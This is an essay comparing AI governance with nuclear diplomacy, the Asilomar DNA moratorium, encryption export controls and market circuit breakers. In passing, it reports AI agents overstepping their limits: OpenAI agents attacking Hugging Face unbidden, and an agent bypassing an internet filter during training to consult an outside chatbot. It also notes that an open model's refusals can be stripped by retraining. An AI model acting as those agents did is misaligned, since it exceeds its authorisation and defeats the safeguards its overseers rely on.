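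### The United States and China in 2026

Nuclear deterrence worked because states feared weapons that would survive an attack and whose owner everyone knew. The United States and China still deter each other this way, and AI would change that only if it helped one of them find the other's hidden submarines and missiles or stop a retaliatory strike. Other uses of AI don't meet the same conditions. A state may not be able to tell who launched a cyberattack against it, and it can't see or count a rival's AI models as it could count missile silos. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being ordered to, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that no leader has chosen. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 may therefore be a better guide to AI than deterrence theory.

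Governments have dealt with such dangers by talking to each other. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

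Progress since then is hard to confirm. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. In December, however, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It quotes Gong Ke, a Chinese AI expert, who wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Until they do, a channel could go unused during the kind of incident it was meant for. A hotline also fails if one side refuses to answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

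Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in any major military decision that involves AI. According to VOA, the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the broader promise, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be difficult, because inspecting a missile can't show whether its commander will think about a machine's recommendation or just approve it. A rule that requires only a human signature doesn't guarantee that the person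 signing will have, as Petrov did, a few minutes and the confidence to disagree with the computer.

Contact between the US and Chinese armed forces is more regular. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November and a meeting in Shanghai later that month on avoiding unsafe encounters. These talks concern ships and aircraft, but officers who already know each other may find it easier to explain an accident involving AI.

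Another important difference from the nuclear case is that private companies build the leading American models, whereas governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord might lead companies to find dangerous faults earlier, but it is voluntary. If Washington promised Beijing to limit the training of large models, it would need a law as well as a treaty to make companies comply.

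The nuclear record suggests that rivals agree first on communication, and accept limits only when both feel vulnerable and each can check on the other. The Baruch Plan failed while only the United States had nuclear weapons, but the Cuban crisis led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months. If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China will agree on little beyond warnings and meetings until an incident frightens both governments, and will then agree on verifiable limits within a year or two. The precedent would prove misleading if they accepted such limits without a scare, or if AI seriously harmed both countries and they still agreed on nothing verifiable.

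## Recombinant DNA and encryption software, 1973–2000

In the 1970s biologists feared that gene splicing would create new diseases, and American intelligence officials feared that strong encryption would let enemies hide their messages. Neither disaster happened. Either the fears were mistaken or the precautions worked, and these explanations imply opposite advice about AI. For gene splicing, we can partly tell which is right, because officials relaxed the rules and scientists carried on experimenting without creating new diseases.

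### Gene splicing and the feared organisms

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the standard method. Besides their main chromosome, bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A scientist cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, mixes it with DNA from a frog or a person, and puts the rejoined loop into a bacterium, which copies the loop each time it divides. The foreign piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, but it can make the bacterium produce a human protein such as insulin.

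Most scientists used the bacterium *E. coli*, which caused concern because many strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Berg later recalled that several scientists feared bacteria carrying SV40 DNA might escape and give people cancer, so he put off further experiments. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned microbiologists' safety habits, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

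### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter that asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would attach DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and asked for no limits on most other work.

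The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, 155 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the research should go ahead. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle, that scientists should match containment to the estimated risk, starting strictly and adjusting as they learned more. The conference still deferred a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

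The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Those of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the whole laboratory, never out through the door |
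| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves |

The guidelines also required biological containment, the use of microbes that survive poorly outside the laboratory. At the lowest level, scientists used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. At the next level, they used a version of K-12 with further defects, and had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so a one-litre spill could leave about 10,000 survivors. Scientists therefore still needed physical barriers when they used weakened bacteria, and large volumes worried people more than small ones.

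### Was the fear of recombinant DNA mistaken?

The evidence soon favoured weaker rules. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous microbe. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he says the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

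Scientists also had to study the hazard without creating it. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar and asked how anyone could discover the real danger "without taking a minimum of risk". Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe limited the risk by working in a P4 laboratory, where they put DNA from a virus that infects mice into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself.

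NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. In January 1980 it lowered the containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). If strict containment had been preventing frequent accidents, accidents should have become more common afterwards, but nobody documented any. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments without harm to public health and concludes that those who had seen no danger were right.

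This is good evidence about ordinary experiments but weaker evidence about rare and dangerous ones. If 200 million experiments caused no harm, the 95% upper limit on the average risk per experiment is about 1.5 in 100 million. But if only one experiment in a million was of a dangerous kind, scientists did 200 of those, and the upper limit for them is 1.5%. NIH also kept restrictions on some of the riskiest work. The weakness of K-12 probably protected people more than physical containment, which was fallible. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had almost certainly come from a laboratory in her building.

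The fear was therefore largely mistaken, but the seven-month pause was still sensible because nobody yet had the evidence that later justified relaxing the rules. The slow revision of the rules afterwards was harder to defend.

### Why the pause held, and who decided

Berg and his colleagues wrote that "several groups" were planning the experiments. The groups were few enough to know one another, and most depended on public money, so NIH could make its rules a condition of funding. The pause was short and applied to competitors too, and no company yet had a product to delay. Scientists also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since they preferred to write the rules themselves.

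Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary Asilomar agreements. Early in 1977, a University of California team racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid before NIH had certified it. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, by Talbot's count, but none reached the floor of either house. Companies therefore remained free to ignore the NIH guidelines, though many followed them.

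Berg says every scientist observed the moratorium, but nobody could check secret laboratories. The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar while it was secretly building Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

Critics objected that the scientists who wanted to do the research had decided what counted as a risk. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers invited the participants and did not seek official representatives of governments. The programme included ethical and legal concerns, but the conference set aside biological warfare, gene therapy and the release of modified crops. Berg replies that most of these were far in the future and that the meeting had to settle whether planned experiments were safe. This defence is fair for gene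 therapy but weak for biological warfare, because the Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme.

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT that required the two highest levels of containment, P3 and P4. During the suspension, a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, which suggests that scientists could have shared the decision with the public without losing the right to experiment.

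### Public-key cryptography and export controls

Older ciphers require two people to share a secret key before they can exchange secret messages. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, gives each person a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it. The RSA method, published soon afterwards, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. In a simplified example, the public key is the pair 55 and 3. To send the number 2, the sender calculates 2³ = 8. The recipient raises 8 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and takes the remainder, which is 2. Anyone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out the private key, 27, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a number hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer.

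The US government treated encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), describes how the agency then met academics in 1979 and agreed with them on limited security reviews. That consensus faded as banks and online shops came to need encryption and felt excluded from decisions about it.

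By the early 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to find one in eight days. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many 128-bit keys. Foreign customers could see that the 40-bit software was weaker, and some bought from companies in countries without such limits.

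### PGP, the Clipper chip and the end of the controls

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators examined whether he had illegally exported a munition, but prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. While the case was open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program.

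The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in 1993. Telephones would contain the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Police with a court order could combine the halves and listen. Civil liberties groups feared mass surveillance, and foreigners had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the police access by forging a 16-bit check, which took a computer at most 65,536 tries. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

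That year a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. A federal court in California also ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court elsewhere agreed in 2000. By then the government had removed most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption.

With encryption, the harm that officials feared partly occurred, since criminals and foreign governments use strong encryption. It was not a disaster, partly because investigators can often attack a device instead of the cipher. In 2020 French and Dutch police read criminals' encrypted messages by infecting their EncroChat phones with malware. The controls probably slowed the spread of encryption, but Vermeer judges that the motivated users who most worried officials could still obtain it. The controls also weakened everyone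 else's security, because programmers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and attackers could still exploit some of them in 2015.

### Why published code is hard to restrict

NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory, and nuclear inspectors can look for missing uranium. Neither method can control the spread of a published program, because copying it uses up no material and recipients need no further help from the author. The scientists who agreed at Asilomar to resume recombinant DNA experiments could also have stopped again at any time, whereas nobody could recall the encryption program PGP once thousands of people had copies.

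Secrecy before publication works better, but only for a while. James Ellis and Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography by 1973. The agency kept it secret, but American academics discovered it independently within a few years.

### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies have also paused some of their work recently. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around an internet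 filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Like the scientists of 1974, the companies stopped particular kinds of work while they improved their safeguards. The companies acted after real incidents, whereas the biologists stopped before anything had gone wrong. Each company also decided alone when to restart, but in 1975 competing laboratories made that decision together, at a meeting whose participants included 21 journalists and other media representatives.

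In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies have made a broader request. They want companies and governments to be able to slow development if necessary, which is more modest than asking for an immediate halt. OpenAI replied that the world may at some point need to pace AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that preparations must be made in advance, because otherwise companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The DNA precedent supports this, since NIH's advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar ended and was ready to turn the agreement into rules.

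In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. He proposed that they give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

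Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents inside OpenAI's own tests.

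### How well the Asilomar precedent fits AI

The moratorium worked because a few identifiable groups could stop together, without giving up much, while experts investigated a specific hazard. AI partly fits this description, since few companies can train the most capable models and their leaders know one another. But these companies depend on investors instead of a public agency. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a share offering. Berg himself doubted that an Asilomar conference could settle disputes in which people have strong economic interests.

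The length of the pause matters for the same reason. If a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week pause would use up about a ninth of its lead, but a year-long pause would put it eight months behind. No company is likely to accept that alone, and competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

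AI developers also lack an equivalent of K-12. They can isolate a model, but they do not know how to make one that is highly capable in the laboratory and reliably unable to function outside it. Because each new model may have new abilities, evidence that justifies relaxing the rules for one may not apply to the next.

The biologists' voluntary rules began to weaken within two years, just before NIH replaced them. This suggests that AI companies will keep to pauses of a few weeks, but that any agreement to slow down for longer will break down by about the end of 2028 unless governments enforce it. If several competitors keep a costly limit beyond that date without a law, that would be evidence against this prediction. Amodei seems to want legislation in any case, and proposes principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

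### Open model weights

Encryption is the closer precedent once a developer publishes a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a home connection of one gigabit a second can download in a little over two hours. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta could remove some copies but could not recall the models.

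A developer can quickly withdraw a closed model or add a safeguard to it. With open weights, users can keep the old version and often remove its refusals with a little extra training. The most important decision therefore comes before release, when the developer can still test what the model would do without its safeguards.

The comparison with encryption is also an argument for publishing model weights. Export controls hurt ordinary users because encryption mainly protected them. Open models can likewise help defenders find flaws in software, let researchers inspect how a model works and let hospitals keep patients' records on their own computers. The argument is weaker for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because a vaccine may take years to develop. It is reasonable to publish most models while withholding those that greatly increase this danger.

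Open models could be easier to control than PGP, which ran on any home computer. The largest models need expensive chips, which governments can track, though some smaller models already run on a laptop. American courts might also give a model's weights less protection than source code, because people write and read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read a trillion numbers, but no high court has settled the question.

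The history of encryption software suggests that banning an AI model after its release would keep it out of large companies' products but would not stop determined users from getting it. Investigators could test this by trying to find a working copy a month after the ban. If they repeatedly failed, that would mean governments have more power over published models than they had over PGP.

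## Automated trading and market crashes since 1987

A stock exchange can stop every trading program connected to it at once. US exchanges adopted this safeguard after the crash of October 1987 and extended it after the crash of 6 May 2010. In both crashes, investors followed automatic rules that made them sell as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. The broker Knight Capital nearly went bankrupt in 2012 for a different reason, when one faulty program repeated a mistake millions of times.

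### How an order book works

Most exchanges now match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose buyers offer $9.99 for 100 shares and $9.98 for another 300, while the cheapest seller asks $10.01. Someone who wants to sell 100 shares immediately gets $9.99 each. Someone who sells 400 uses up both offers, and the next seller has to accept the best remaining offer, perhaps $9.90. The 2-cent gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is called the spread. It is a cost of trading immediately, because a person who buys at $10.01 and changes their mind can get back only $9.99.

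A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Market makers provide much of this liquidity by offering to buy and sell at the same time, and they earn the spread between the two prices. But when nearly everyone else is selling, market makers end up holding shares that are losing value. They then lower their bids or withdraw them, so liquidity tends to disappear when sellers most need it.

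Investors who want to trade the whole market often use index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index such as the S&P 500. Selling these contracts is faster and cheaper than selling the shares of 500 companies. If futures become cheaper than the shares, traders called arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares until the prices match again. Heavy selling of futures in Chicago can therefore lower share prices in New York within minutes.

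### October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares at each price level, and the fund's adviser sold as prices fell and bought as they rose, usually in the futures market. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which the banker Nicholas Brady chaired, under a typical model a fund would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in prices. This made sense for a single fund, but by October 1987 advisers managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way, and nobody had agreed to buy what they would all have to sell at once.

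Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after the US government reported an unexpectedly large trade deficit and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. The models required at least $12 billion of sales, but the advisers had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict these sales, so they sold first and hoped to buy back more cheaply.

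On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. One fund sold shares in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. The New York Stock Exchange relied on specialists, dealers who had a duty to keep trading orderly, but together they could buy at most about $3 billion of shares on a day when investors sold $21 billion. Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded, which was only a small fraction of what their models required them to sell.

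The task force described the funds as victims of an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund could see that selling was easy on a normal day, but it could not infer from this what would happen if every other fund tried to sell too.

A simple model shows how much such a feedback loop can add to a fall. Suppose prices first fall by *d*, and the automatic selling this triggers causes a further fall of *g* × *d*, which triggers more selling, and so on. The total is

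*d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d*/(1 − *g*),

as long as *g* is less than 1. If the first fall is 3%, the total is 6% when *g* is 0.5 and 30% when *g* is 0.9. The value of *g* depends on how much the funds sell and on how many buyers there are. If a 10% fall makes funds sell $12 billion of shares, and these sales lower prices by another 5%, then *g* is 0.5. If buyers are scarcer and the same sales lower prices by 9%, *g* is 0.9.

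The model is only an illustration. In a real crash *g* changes from minute to minute, because low prices attract some buyers and frighten others away. But the model shows why a small loss of buyers can make a crash much worse, and why an interruption could help most when *g* is high. After five rounds with *g* at 0.9, prices have fallen only about 12% and most of the fall is still to come, whereas with *g* at 0.5 the fall is almost complete.

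Portfolio insurance was probably not the main reason investors wanted to sell. GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, blamed a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. The economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that October, including markets where funds used little portfolio insurance. The task force answered that foreign markets would naturally follow New York. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how far New York would have fallen without portfolio insurance.

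There is stronger evidence that portfolio insurance made the American crash faster. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. on the Monday, the Dow fell by almost 9%, and portfolio insurers made about 41% of the futures trades that did not involve dealers on the exchange floor. They also sold about $900 million of shares in New York in the same period.

By Tuesday the crash threatened the firms that traded shares as well as their customers. Two New York investment banks waited until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion that the Chicago futures exchange's clearing house owed them, while false rumours spread that the clearing house was failing. Fear of such failures made traders reluctant to deal with each other. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to lend whatever the financial system needed, and no major firm defaulted. The Dow returned to its August 1987 peak within about two years.

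### 6 May 2010

By 2010 the most important futures on US shares were E-mini contracts, which traded entirely by computer on an exchange in Chicago. The exchange's owner, CME, did not require anyone to act as a market maker for them. Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold a large position for long.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, when investors were already nervous about European government debt, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), treats this sale as the start of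 the crash. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using programs that also took account of price and time.

The 9% rule created a feedback loop of its own. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades raised the volume that Waddell & Reed's program used to gauge how much the market could absorb. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would raise its sales from 1,800 to 9,000, even if no more people wanted to keep the contracts.

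Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade to find out how much the intermediaries could absorb. They classified accounts by their trading over the previous three days, so that the crash itself would not affect the classification. High-frequency traders and other market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, but the fund's program had sold around 35,000 by 2:45. Others had to buy the rest, and few would do so except at a much lower price.

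By 2:45:28 the offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. CME's chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010), told the Senate that just before then the price had dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in half a second. Sales of only 1,100 contracts caused this drop. The spread, normally a quarter of a point, briefly reached 6.5 points.

At that moment CME's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then restarted with an auction that set a single opening price. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their level before the crash.

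Individual shares did worse, because they traded on many exchanges with no pause in trading that applied to all of them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, so investors who had sold got their shares back.

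### Who caused the crash of 2010?

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted the market, arguing in a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. This comparison is misleading, because most of those trades involved people passing contracts back and forth. It is better to compare the firm's sales with the number of contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold. By 2:45 it had sold almost six times that many. A stronger point in the firm's favour is that it sold the other 40,000 contracts after 2:45, while prices were mostly recovering. A large sale could therefore cause a crash only in a market that was already short of buyers.

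Researchers disagree about why buyers were so scarce. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the debate, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that market makers were losing money to better-informed traders in the hours before the crash, which would have given the market makers a reason to withdraw. Menkveld and Yueshen think the arbitrage that normally links E-minis to a large S&P 500 fund may have broken down. A large sale could have triggered the crash under either explanation.

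Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in much the same way as on the three days before. The traders therefore hadn't suddenly changed their strategy, but they could still have made the crash worse. A strategy that works in a calm market can do this if it generates a lot of trading without absorbing many sales.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders just above the market price for more than two hours, and changed or replaced them over 19,000 times. These orders made up 20 to 29% of all visible offers to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and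 in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

His plea does not show that he caused the crash. He spoofed on many other days when the market did not collapse, and he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the worst of the fall. The fake orders may have discouraged some buyers and so made the market more fragile. On the available evidence, the best explanation is still a very large and badly designed sale at a time when traders were nervous, though spoofing may have contributed. The authorities took five years to charge him, which shows how hard it can be to work out who did what among millions of automated orders.

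### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight computers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but forgot the eighth. No colleague checked the work, because Knight's written procedures did not require it.

The eighth computer still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into small pieces and sent them out until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers had moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg. The new software reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying this signal reached the eighth computer, which kept sending out pieces after the orders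 were complete.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's faulty system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million. The program was far too simple to have aims of its own, but it nearly destroyed the company, which survived only because other firms invested $400 million within days.

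Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then noticed a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit did not stop any orders because Knight had not connected it to the system that sent them. When technicians tried to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the seven computers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those computers too.

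A 2010 rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that stopped orders above a set financial limit. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about its compliance that March. The staff who reviewed Knight's controls had mostly listed the existing ones and never asked what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC 2013).

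### Automated trading on ordinary days

Automated trading has also made it cheaper to buy and sell shares. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld tested this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its best prices automatically instead of relying on specialists' staff, which made automated trading easier. The exchange introduced the change to different shares at different times, so the economists could compare shares that had it with shares that didn't yet.

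Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found that automated trading narrowed spreads for large companies' shares but had no clear effect for small ones. Market makers' earnings rose for a time, which suggests that customers did not get the whole benefit at once. The researchers also warn that share prices were mostly rising and fairly calm in the period they studied, so the results don't show whether automated traders keep spreads narrow in a crisis, and the events of 2010 suggest that they may not.

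Part of the cost of trading now comes from a race for speed. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $10.00 and news raises their value to $10.01. The market maker will try to cancel the offer, while other firms try to buy the shares before the cancellation arrives. Market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose in these races, so ordinary investors pay for those losses.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, so the researchers used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest companies. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about 20% of trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80%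 of the wins and losses.

The races cost investors about 0.005% of the value of their trades, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. That is too little for most people to notice, but Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that it amounts to about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. They calculate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. An exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them at one price. No trading firm can end them alone, because a firm that stopped buying faster equipment would lose to those that continued.

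Automated trading has probably been good for most investors on most days. Each trade brings a small benefit, but crashes cause rare, large losses, so several calm years are weak evidence about the risk.

### Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. Exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after 1987, as Brady's task force had recommended. Under current US rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The market-wide breakers did not stop trading in May 2010 because prices did not fall far enough. That month the SEC told Congress it was working with the exchanges on pauses in trading of individual shares. Since 2013 the exchanges have also rejected trades in a share if the price is too far from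 its average over the previous five minutes.

The record of trading halts is mixed.

| Date | Halt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1987 | Chicago stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for about 45 minutes | The Dow rose 125 points, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened |
| 6 May 2010 | CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds | E-minis recovered, but many shares kept falling |
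| 24 August 2015 | US exchanges made nearly 1,300 separate pauses in shares and funds | Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held |
| 4 and 7 January 2016 | Chinese exchanges closed for the day after falls of 7% | The authorities suspended the rule within a week |
| March 2020 | US exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days | Prices fell further over the month, but trading resumed normally each time |

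Prices often rebound after an extreme fall, so a recovery after a halt doesn't prove that the halt caused it. The five-second pause in 2010 is better evidence than most halts, because prices had been collapsing within fractions of a second and steadied as soon as trading resumed. CME Group (2010) also credits the pause, though it was praising its own system. It called for the same procedures in all markets, especially the stock market, because shares trade in so many places.

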